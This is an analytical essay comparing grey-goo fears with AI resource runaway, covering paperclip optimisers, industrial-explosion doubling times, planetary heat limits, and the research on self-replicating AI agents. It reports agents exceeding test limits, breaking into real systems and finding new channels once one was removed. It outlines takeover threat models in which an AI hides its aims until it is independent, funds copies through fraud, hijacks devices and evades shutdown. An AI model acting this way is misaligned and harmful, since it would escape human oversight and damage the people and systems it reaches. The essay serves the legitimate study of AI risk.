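The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used a similar example in 2003, an AI with the goal of making paperclips. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI manages a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into paperclips, then larger and larger parts of the universe. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion" because the system turns everything it can reach into equipment for its goal. This can happen even when the product is tiny. In another of his examples, an AI asked to settle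 a famous mathematical conjecture rebuilds the solar system as computing hardware.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story about an AI called Sable. According to the review in The Spectator, Sable escapes from its makers and builds nanofactories that produce tiny machines as strong as diamond. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the planet heats until the oceans boil and only machines can survive. The story is close to Freitas's scenarios of 2000, which also include a darkened sky and waste heat, except that here an AI plans the copying.

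Nobody in the story writes down a bad goal. In the online note *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that training an AI to be effective also gives it tendencies, such as never wasting a scarce resource. In another note, *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story is not a prediction and warn against fixing on one narrative, since each choice in it may look plausible by itself. If a story made ten choices, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole story would have about an 11 per cent chance of being right. Any detailed story has this problem, but the argument for resource runaway does not depend on the details of this one.

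### The argument beside the warning of 1986

The argument has three premises: more matter and energy always help a little in pursuing an open-ended goal, the AI can build industry that builds more industry, and nobody stops it. Like Drexler's argument, it also requires some way for the process to start.

| | Grey goo in 1986 | Resource runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system consumes | Copying itself takes material | Matter and energy serve its goal |
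| What lets it grow | Replicators outdo organisms and feed on natural matter | Industry builds more industry |
| Why nobody stops it | The replicators spread too fast for an unprepared world | The system grows too fast, hides its aims or outwits people |
| How it starts | A laboratory accident | A goal that its developers did not intend |

Self-replicators consume material by definition, so Drexler did not have to argue that they would. Anyone making the AI argument does have to show why a system would keep consuming, and the answer depends on facts about goals and training that nobody fully understands.

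The AI version of the argument is stronger on the second row. Nobody has designed a replicator that could feed itself outdoors, but industry already turns rock, air and sunlight into machines, and uses those machines to mine more rock. Whether it could do so without people is still an open question.

### Consuming for a goal and consuming to copy

Grey goo consumes matter only to copy itself, whereas an optimiser consumes it to achieve some other goal and need not copy itself at all. AI software can copy itself, but the paperclip AI could remain a single program that ran mines and mills by remote control. The program might also use self-replicators, like Sable's generators, as tools and switch them off when they had made enough.

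Unlike a free-range replicator, an optimiser could build with iron and silicon and run on sunlight or nuclear power, so it would have less reason to start by digesting a forest. It could still destroy the forest by covering the land, blocking the light or heating the air.

An optimiser could get energy from seawater as well as from living things, by fusing the deuterium it contains, a heavy form of hydrogen. Seawater has about 33 grams of deuterium per cubic metre, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms in all the oceans. Fusing it would release some 4 × 10³⁰ joules. That is 40 million times the roughly 10²³ joules released by burning the whole biosphere, and about a thousand times the energy needed to boil the oceans away. No fusion plant yet supplies a power grid.

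An optimiser could also choose when to grow. Finney had pointed out that replicators eating a city could not hide. An industry, however, could expand in full view if it sold people things they wanted. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that an AI which needed a complete chain of robot factories would behave very well until it had one, explaining to investors and governments how profitable the factories could be.

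An optimiser looks easier to deal with than grey goo in two respects. Disabling the computers that direct its machines might stop them all, whereas destroying half a population of replicators leaves the other half copying. An optimiser can also have a goal that it is able to finish, while replicators have no set number of copies at which they stop.

### Whether a goal has to be open-ended

Most tasks that people give to machines have an end, but an AI could keep working after reaching it. Bostrom argued that an AI whose only goal was to make at least a million paperclips would never be completely certain it had succeeded, since it might have miscounted. It could therefore go on building instruments to count them again.

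How far the system would go depends on whether its goal penalises using more resources. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra tonne of counting equipment halves the chance of an undetected mistake. The chance after n tonnes is 2⁻ⁿ, which never reaches zero, so the next tonne always helps a little. But even a tiny penalty for each tonne would keep the task small. If the penalty is one trillionth of the value of success, the system stops after 39 tonnes, because the gain from the fortieth would be smaller than the penalty. With a penalty a thousand times smaller, it stops after 49.

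It is hard to write a penalty that covers every kind of resource and every harmful side effect, including those the designers did not think of. If a system's tendencies come from its training, as in the story of Sable, there may be nowhere to write the penalty.

Another proposal is a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan that is good enough. The title of Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post "Satisficers want to become maximisers" (2011) states the usual worry. If the system may choose any plan expected to produce at least a hundred paperclips, it may choose to build a machine that makes them for ever. A designer can avoid this by capping the value of the result, so that the hundred-and-first paperclip is worth nothing. The system would still have a reason to make sure it had the first hundred, which brings back the problem of the counting equipment.

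Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument in the note *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*. A trained AI would probably have many preferences, and most of them might be easy to satisfy. They argue that a single one without an upper limit is enough. In symbols, if the system values

U = min(x, 1) + ε × y

then x stops mattering once it reaches 1, but more y is always better, however small ε is. People's wish for oxygen has a limit, while their wish to make the world better may not, so their preferences as a whole have none either.

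The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out preferences that would count against consuming everything. People who want to improve the world without limit usually do not steal a neighbour's house to do it, because they also care about the neighbour. An AI with an unlimited preference might likewise have other preferences that ruled out the worst ways of pursuing it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be strange and alien, in which case it would have such a safeguard only by luck.

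People might not need much luck to survive. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an optimiser that could build in space would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. *Resources for Chapter 5* lists this hope among those that the book answers. Even a slight preference for sparing people could be enough to protect them. Without one, the optimiser would still gain by taking that tiny share of the energy, and the Earth would be its nearest source of matter when it started.

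Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a safety measure that relies on some AI goals being bounded. Some unintended preferences, such as wanting a high score in training, might take very few resources to satisfy, and refusing would needlessly give the AI a reason to work against its developers. Developers could therefore satisfy such preferences as long as they had not caught the AI behaving dangerously. The essay acknowledges that a satisfied AI might try less hard or turn to more ambitious goals, and that there would still be a high risk of an AI far more powerful than people taking control.

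In a talk to a 2008 workshop, Omohundro argued that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful AI to the same basic architecture, in which it acts like the rational agent of economic theory, whose preferences are consistent. Economists argue that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original drink. An AI that removed this waste would have consistent preferences, but those preferences could still be limited. For example, an AI that most preferred to leave the world as it found it would be perfectly consistent. The argument from consistency therefore supports the claim that an advanced AI would pursue its goals efficiently, but it leaves open whether those goals have a limit.

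### Industry without nanotechnology

Sable's machines are as speculative as Drexler's, but the premise about industry does not depend on them. *If Drexler Is Wrong* argues that if nanotechnology fails, an AI might use engineered organisms to build large machines, and if that fails too, it could use robot factories that copy themselves with ordinary machinery. The post cites Carl Feynman's estimate that such factories could double in about five weeks.

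A reader guessed that a machine shop working alone would take about five years to replicate its own equipment, roughly fifty times the five-week estimate. Machine shops can make most of the parts of another machine shop, but in practice they buy them from the rest of the economy, which can produce them much faster. Even after five years, the shop would still need to buy electronics, special steels and perhaps bearings. Adding robots for mining and forestry would take longer still.

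One way to narrow the gap is to treat the whole economy as the self-replicator. John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself, also studied how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used this approach in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

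Binder published the calculation in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He started with American government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors and show what each buys from the others. He added how much equipment each sector holds and how fast it wears out, then replaced the workers in his model with robots and computers. He looked for the mix of industries that could expand fastest while the proportions between them stayed the same. In that mix, machinery grows from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from about 5 per cent to nearly 20.

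Robots are a small part of the cost. A humanoid robot that cost $30,000 to make and worked nearly full-time would do about $260,000 worth of work in a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Factories, machines and buildings take much longer to pay for themselves. The table gives Binder's results for plants that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

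| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at realistic cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These figures assume no technical progress beyond automation. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allowed for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for older production methods that used more labour and less machinery. With these changes, his central estimate of the maximum rate was a doubling every four to eight months.

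Other researchers have considered faster growth. Binder counts the estimate for full automation in Davidson and Hadshar (2025) as close to his own. Davidson and Hadshar work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes three phases, in which AIs first direct human workers, robots then copy themselves without human help, and atomically precise manufacturing finally arrives. It also discusses the case for doubling times of about a week and how natural resources might limit growth.

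Replies to the essay *The Industrial Explosion* suggested an even quicker route through biology. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, so an AI might breed engineered insects in bulk and merge them into large working animals through a change like a caterpillar's into a butterfly. Critics replied that merging millions of insects would produce too much heat, and that real flies can learn very little of what an AI would need them to do.

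### How quickly the power supply could copy itself

Industry needs more energy as it grows, and this limits its growth rate much as replication time does for Freitas's replicators. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to build it. This period plays the same part as τ in the growth formula, so the number of panels could double no faster than once every seven days.

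Today's solar plants would be far too slow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder put the payback time at about 1.6 years for a solar electricity system built with present methods, including the materials and equipment behind it. He then designed a thin plastic-film panel meant to last only one year, since an economy that doubles every few months does not need panels that last 25. The panel would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day. Including cables, batteries and transmission over 1,000 kilometres raises this to about ten days. After accounting for factories and transport delays, he estimated that the power supply could double every ten days to a month.

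The payback calculation also helps explain why Freitas's airborne machines were so fast. They would use sunlight where they caught it, without cables or storage. Binder accepts that nanotechnology working in this local way might double energy production in several days, but if it had to store power and send it across a country, doubling would take weeks too.

Nobody has built his system, which requires a type of solar cell not yet produced at large scale. He developed the design with the help of an AI model. He points out that robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains than solar film, so they might hold back the economy more than energy does.

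Current robot production is far from these rates. Annual production across all types of robot doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, although that number had been doubling every six months. A shortage of precision gearing currently caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, which five more doublings would reach.

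Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation will not happen, which he concedes may be right. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that growth would rise dramatically if production were automated so that machines could make more machines, but that automating research alone might not be enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether machines will be able to do every necessary job. If even a few essential jobs still needed people, growth would slow to the pace at which those people could work.

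### Nine doublings

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy. In Freitas's heat balance, an extra 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much, warms the Earth by about 4°C. Industry would reach that level after nine doublings of energy use (2⁹ = 512), which takes nine years if energy use doubles every year and eighteen months if it doubles every two months. About five further doublings would bring the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water.

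| Doubling time | 4°C warmer (9 doublings) | 100°C (about 14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years (growth of 1 per cent a year) | 630 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 14 years |
| 8 months | 6 years | 9 years |
| 4 months | 3 years | nearly 5 years |
| 2 months | 18 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 5 weeks (Feynman's robot factories) | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1 hour (Sable's generators) | 9 hours | 14 hours |

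The top row resembles an estimate by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, quoted in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, that energy use could warm the Earth by about 3°C within a thousand years. Automation would bring about the same problem in less than a decade.

At 10¹⁶ watts, the top hundred metres of the ocean alone would take several years to warm by nearly 4°C, so in the faster rows the power would reach each level well before the temperature did. The hourly row shows only the growth in power. Heating the oceans to 100°C, before boiling any of the water away, would take about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, which is more than 40 years' output at the 14-doubling level. Sable's generators would have to keep doubling for several more hours to do it within a year.

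Generators that doubled every hour would also need to produce about 19 kilowatts per kilogram, assuming that building each kilogram takes 100 megajoules, the figure Drexler gave for building with molecular machines. Large jet engines come fairly close to that for their weight, but how to build a tiny machine that runs on fusion remains unsolved.

The figure of nine doublings also rests on the assumption that the power does not come from sunlight, since solar power adds little new heat. By Binder's figures, the world's fossil fuel reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, which would last about five weeks at 10¹⁶ watts. Only nuclear power could sustain that output for longer, and a nuclear plant takes much longer to build than a field of solar film.

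Solar power would reach another limit first, the supply of land. Binder calculates that covering all the land on Earth with his panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, a little over eight doublings from today. An industry that size would leave no room for farms or forests, even if it hardly warmed the planet. Some materials would run short sooner, with known reserves of iodine and caesium running out at about 10¹⁴ watts, after two or three doublings, and tin becoming scarce near 10¹⁵. Freitas's replicators faced similar shortages of sulphur and nitrogen, but an industry directed by an optimiser could change its designs or find new supplies. It could extract iodine from seawater, for example, and might use solar cells that contain no caesium.

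Computing would produce heat as well. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats growing AI infrastructure as an engine whose waste heat rises in proportion to the amount and speed of its computation. This holds for a given kind of chip, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. Better chips do more calculations per joule, but an optimiser with an open-ended goal would have reason to use the saved energy for more computation. Heat would still limit what it could do on Earth. Machines that could tolerate 500 K (227°C) would allow only about two more doublings than machines that stopped at 100°C, and after that the industry would have to slow down or move into space.

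### Whether anyone could stop it

Drexler's replicators would have left people hours or days to respond. A robot industry that doubled every year would leave them years, and they could watch its mines, smelters and power plants spread across the land. In 1986, speed could explain why nobody would stop the replicators, but the slower estimates need a different explanation.

Part of the defence is that people might not want to stop the industry from growing, because it would be making somebody rich and countries that held back would fall behind. Binder compares two countries that start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the production of the second. His interview with Forethought, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers why such competition makes restraint unstable. This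 argument applies even to an AI that does exactly what its owners ask, so it explains why the industry might grow but doesn't show that anybody would lose control of it.

A capable optimiser would also plan for interference. It could hide its aims while it still depended on human workers and suppliers, then act on them once the factories could run alone. Factories would be harder to hide than a speck of replicators, and the period of dependence would give people time to test the system and correct it. One reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong* thought that an AI limited to robot factories might give people two or three attempts to get its goals right.

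Another reply to the same post questioned whether early AIs could move faster. The computers available when the first such systems appeared might not support an AI clever enough to design nanotechnology. If so, an early AI would first have to help build many more computers, which could take years. It might even oppose further progress, because a more capable successor would endanger its goals as well as people. Neither possibility is a reliable safeguard, but each makes a sudden takeover less certain.

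A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds an AI that surpasses people. The doubling times matter for the last two. If machines could copy themselves in an hour, people would have to get the goals right before the machines existed. If each doubling took a year, much would depend on whether governments were willing to shut down a profitable industry while it still needed them.

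## AI programs that copy themselves

Factories would take weeks or months to double, but a program can copy itself in the time it takes to move a file. The AI system most like a replicator would be one that spread from computer to computer. It would need computing power, which it could rent or steal. Freitas's questions about replicators therefore also apply to it: what it would consume, how fast it could multiply, what trace it would leave, and whether defenders could keep up.

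### The Morris worm

In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler used the Morris worm as their example of a self-replicator. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm on 2 November 1988. It entered computers through flaws in common programs and by guessing weak passwords, and each new copy looked for more computers to enter. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, most within a day.

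Morris had tried to limit the worm's growth. A new copy checked whether another was already running on the same computer and, if so, usually shut itself down. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking the signal that a copy was running, so Morris made about one copy in seven stay regardless. Copies piled up until the computers could do little besides run them. This was close to the kind of accident Drexler had warned about two years earlier, and it could happen because Morris had already built a program that could run outside the laboratory.

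The worm ran on only two types of computer, though, and always broke in the same few ways. Programmers analyzed it within a day or two and told other sites how to close the openings. Later worms had the same weakness, but Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, showed how a language model could remove it. Their worm works out a separate attack for each computer it meets, and it runs the model on computers it has already taken over. This makes it closer than Morris's worm to the omnivorous replicator of 1986. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* ("Artificial intelligence as a household virus"), the researchers kept the worm on an isolated network and left out some operating details for fear of misuse.

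### What the copies would live on

A language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it type commands or move files. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including weights, code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the folder that holds them can copy them like any other file. The copy runs on a computer that already exists, so the agent does not have to build it a body.

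METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described how a population of self-copying AI agents might grow in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024). First, somebody steals or publishes a model's weights, or an AI copies them out itself. Agents running that model then earn money, honestly or through crime, and spend it on computing power for more copies. They spread the copies over many hidden groups of computers so that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR saw no decisive barrier to the population growing large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

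One of METR's examples was email fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's manager or supplier and ask for a payment. The FBI received reports of about $2.9 billion in such losses in 2023. If AI agents took 5 per cent of that, they would have $145 million a year, enough to rent about 8,000 high-end AI chips year-round at $2 an hour each.

A population that rents its computing power can grow only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose, for illustration, that every copy needs one chip and that starting a new copy takes a deposit of a month's rent, or $1,440. The replication time is then

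τ = K / (r − c)

where K is the cost of starting a copy, r is what a copy earns in an hour and c is the hourly rent. A copy that earned $4 an hour would save the deposit in 30 days, so the population would double about every three weeks. At $10 an hour it would double in about five days. If earnings fell below the rent, the copies would start to shut down.

The copies would have to bid for chips against ordinary businesses, which could use them to run similar models honestly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power may become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. At ten times the price, the fraud money would rent only about 800 chips. Companies that rent out chips can also check who their customers are, and a larger population of copies would be easier to notice.

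Stealing computing power would avoid the rent and the checks. Datacentres hold the best chips, but millions of poorly protected household devices are easier to break into. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million, many of them cheap television boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026) of the AI company Anthropic examined whether such devices could support an AI model in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

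A model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) was split across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) a second, or roughly 25,000 words a day.

Each copy needs 15 boxes, so a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies. Centrum.cz reports the researchers' estimate that together they would have at most the computing power of about 40 high-end chips. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* ("The Claude team is at it again") puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second. At the speed measured on the boxes, it would be about 52,000, so the estimate seems to assume faster devices. Either way, two million stolen boxes would supply only about a two-hundredth of the computing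 power that the fraud money could rent.

Some agents could spread without carrying a model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few tiny text files and a free program, and that think by calling a model on someone else's computers. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the text files. But it depends on the model's provider, much as the replicator in Drexler's bottle depended on prepared chemicals, and the provider can refuse to serve it. The essay does not present these agents as a likely threat to human existence, but predicts that they will cause harm as computer viruses do. One reader predicted that once a niche could support a few of them, they would multiply until they filled it.

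### What the tests have measured

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could copy themselves without human help. In ten trials, a model from Meta succeeded 50 per cent of the time and one from Alibaba 90 per cent, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them suitable tools. A critical reading, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, called the task rather trivial, since it mostly meant copying a running program to another file system in about 30 steps. The models did not have to find a computer, pay for it or break into it.

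The UK's AI Security Institute tested these missing steps separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), which has 201 tasks in four areas: gaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. Models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. In one of the hardest tasks, an agent had to place copies of itself across a network, and each copy had to be able to do the same.

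The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute warned that the results might not carry over to real conditions. When it first published the tests, it also cautioned that a model that passed every part might still fail to complete the whole process. Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task.

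In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the American safety group Palisade Research tested the steps together. An agent had to break into a server, move a complete model and its software there, and start a copy that could attack the next server. Agents running models with public weights copied themselves. Agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen model instead. The success rates in the table come from a Romanian report, Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* ("AI self-replication is no longer science fiction"), and the 2025 result comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

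| Model doing the copying | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | about 5 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81 per cent |

The success rate rose from 5 to 81 per cent in less than a year, but Palisade had deliberately given every server a security flaw. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The agents had also been told to copy themselves, so the rates measure only how well they could do it, not whether a model would try unasked.

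Zhou and Freeman studied whether a model could get another one running on unfamiliar hardware. They left out the step of breaking into the machine because other researchers had already shown that models could do it. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of machine. They then simulated a network of eight Android devices, each with an unprotected entry point. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, spread a smaller model to all eight in four out of five trials and to seven in the fifth.

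Tom's Hardware pointed out that GLM-5.2 was not copying itself. It ran on a separate server because it was far too large for the cheap devices, and no smaller model completed the sequence without its help. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Their forecast is for a simplified test, and a model spreading in the real world would also have to find its own way into each device.

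### How fast copies could multiply

Palisade's fastest published chain gives a rough replication speed. According to Antena 3, Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single powerful chip, spread over computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It made three new copies in a row, taking about 54 minutes for each. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

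If every copy kept making others at that pace, the population would double every 54 minutes. But this model succeeded in only a third of its attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the population would grow by a third in each round and double about every 2.2 hours. The television boxes would be much slower. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller of two models took 28 to 51 hours to set up a model, and the larger took 71 to 150 hours.

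The table shows how long each would take to grow from one copy to about 131,000, which takes 17 doublings. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could support about that many copies.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain, if every attempt succeeded | 54 minutes | 15 hours |
| Palisade's chain, at a one-in-three success rate | 2.2 hours | 37 hours |
| Smaller model in the Anthropic study | 28 to 51 hours | 20 to 36 days |
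| Larger model in the Anthropic study | 71 to 150 hours | 50 to 106 days |

The first two rows assume a supply of 131,000 unprotected servers, each with a powerful chip, and nobody knows whether that many exist. The last two rows leave out the time needed to find and enter new devices. All four assume that no copy fails or loses its computer. As with the replicators in Drexler's bottle, growth would slow as suitable machines ran low.

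An agent that could improve its methods might extend that supply. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models*, an agent that copies its weights file replicates without evolving, because the copy is perfect. Zhou and Freeman let each generation pass on notes on which methods had worked or failed. With these notes and no change to its weights, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones. Encrypting a replicator's plan, as the Foresight Institute recommended for nanomachines, would not prevent this kind of change.

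### What the copies would give away

Traffic between other people's computers might reveal copies running on them, though heat would not. O'Reilly told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time a model copied itself to a new computer would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* agreed that moving a full model is very different from moving a small worm.

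That is a good objection to large models spreading through monitored networks, but it is weaker for the small models that would run in people's homes. A model with 8 billion parameters can be compressed to about 5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, and few households check what their television box downloads. Zhou and Freeman also note that a worm could fetch the weights again from a public website, where its download would look like anyone else's.

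If defenders did notice the copies, they would need to remove them faster than they multiplied, which is Freitas's defence condition in another form. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) ("Anthropic warns"), a Russian report, gives the encouraging example of internet providers isolating infected customers, which removed 92 per cent of infections by Mirai, a 2016 botnet, within 14 days. At that pace the number of infected devices halves every 3.8 days, or 92 hours. This would shrink the larger model's population only if that population took more than 92 hours to double, and the smaller model would multiply faster than its copies were removed.

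The 92 per cent figure appears to come from a trial that followed about 220 customers of one provider, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the whole internet could respond. Prevention might do more. Britain already bans the default passwords that let Mirai in, which leaves such a worm fewer devices to spread through. But a model that could devise new attacks would not depend on one kind of weakness, as Mirai did.

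Experts disagree about how urgent this is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet within a year. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the research that followed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought such an outbreak was possible but not certain. The estimate of 40 chips supports Martin on the near term, because that is too little computing power for much difficult reasoning. Two million hijacked devices could still overwhelm websites with traffic, but botnets have done that for years without AI.

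### How quickly people noticed in 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested detection and response, although none was an outbreak of self-copying AI. In one, OpenAI's agents acted together outside the limits of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

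Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that some of its models had also entered real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic had the records but missed these break-ins for up to three months, and looked for them only after another company's disclosure.

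The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster when its own agents misbehaved. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken harmful action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test.

Stopping agents sometimes took more than one attempt. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says that when researchers removed a channel through which OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages, the agents reportedly found another. But in all these cases the models ran on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. Stopping copies running in two million homes would take the cooperation of many internet providers and of owners who did not know their devices were infected.

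## Whether the reasons for dropping grey goo also apply to AI

Nobody has built a free-range replicator. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers would have no reason to, since a factory with fixed machinery would make the same goods more easily. That argument probably did more than any calculation to end serious worry about grey goo. Drexler has since made a similar argument about AI, that people can get what they want from very capable AI without building an independent agent that pursues its own goal. If he is right, people have no more reason to build an AI that could start a resource runaway than they had to build a free-range replicator.

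### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk to a London conference, Drexler (2018) argued that people had formed their ideas about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) when real AI was rudimentary, and had relied on what they knew of human thinking. By 2018 they could reason from many working systems, some of which outperformed people at particular tasks. In a book-length report in 2019, Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. Peter McCluskey, who had criticised Freitas's heat calculation in 2000, reviewed the report on his blog, Bayesian Investor, and read it as a rival to the picture Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted.

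In Drexler's model, an AI service does one kind of task on request and then stops. A large enough collection of services could do whatever a single general agent could, including develop better services. This repeats the main step of the 2004 paper, which replaced a small, self-contained device with fixed machines that each did one job. Like the blacksmith's tools in that paper, AI tools can help people make better tools without any one system rewriting itself.

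In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler says he expects AI systems to have no drive to survive or grow unless their design or training produces one. Animals have these drives because ancestors that lacked them left no descendants. By contrast, AI training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors on a task, and researchers keep the designs that perform best. Neither step rewards a model for lasting longer or owning more. Drexler compares this process to breeding farm animals, which gain the traits people want and often lose the ones they would need in the wild. He accepts that language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and can imitate them, but he thinks developers can change an imitated habit more easily than a built-in drive.

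Drexler also objects to how people use the argument about AI drives. More resources help an agent pursuing a final goal, but a system that only reasons about goals when asked may not be pursuing one. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which follows an analysis by Dmitri Gallow, likewise separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will seek it. Money helps with nearly everything people want, yet most people do not spend their lives trying to get as much of it as possible.

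Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 of his essays, applies this to ordinary work. A job with a specification, a deadline and a budget rewards a system for using as little as possible, so using extra matter and energy counts against it, whereas the paperclip AI benefits from using more. Without the budget, even a system with a limited goal might keep using resources, like Bostrom's paperclip counter.

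Drexler proposes that several models draw up competing plans and that people choose among them with the help of AI critics, rather than relying on one system to respect its own budget. Specialised systems would then carry out the pieces with limited money and authority, while others monitored the results. He expects these systems not to conspire, because they would have opposing jobs, but he offers no experiment to support this. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, though it did not test an arrangement like his.

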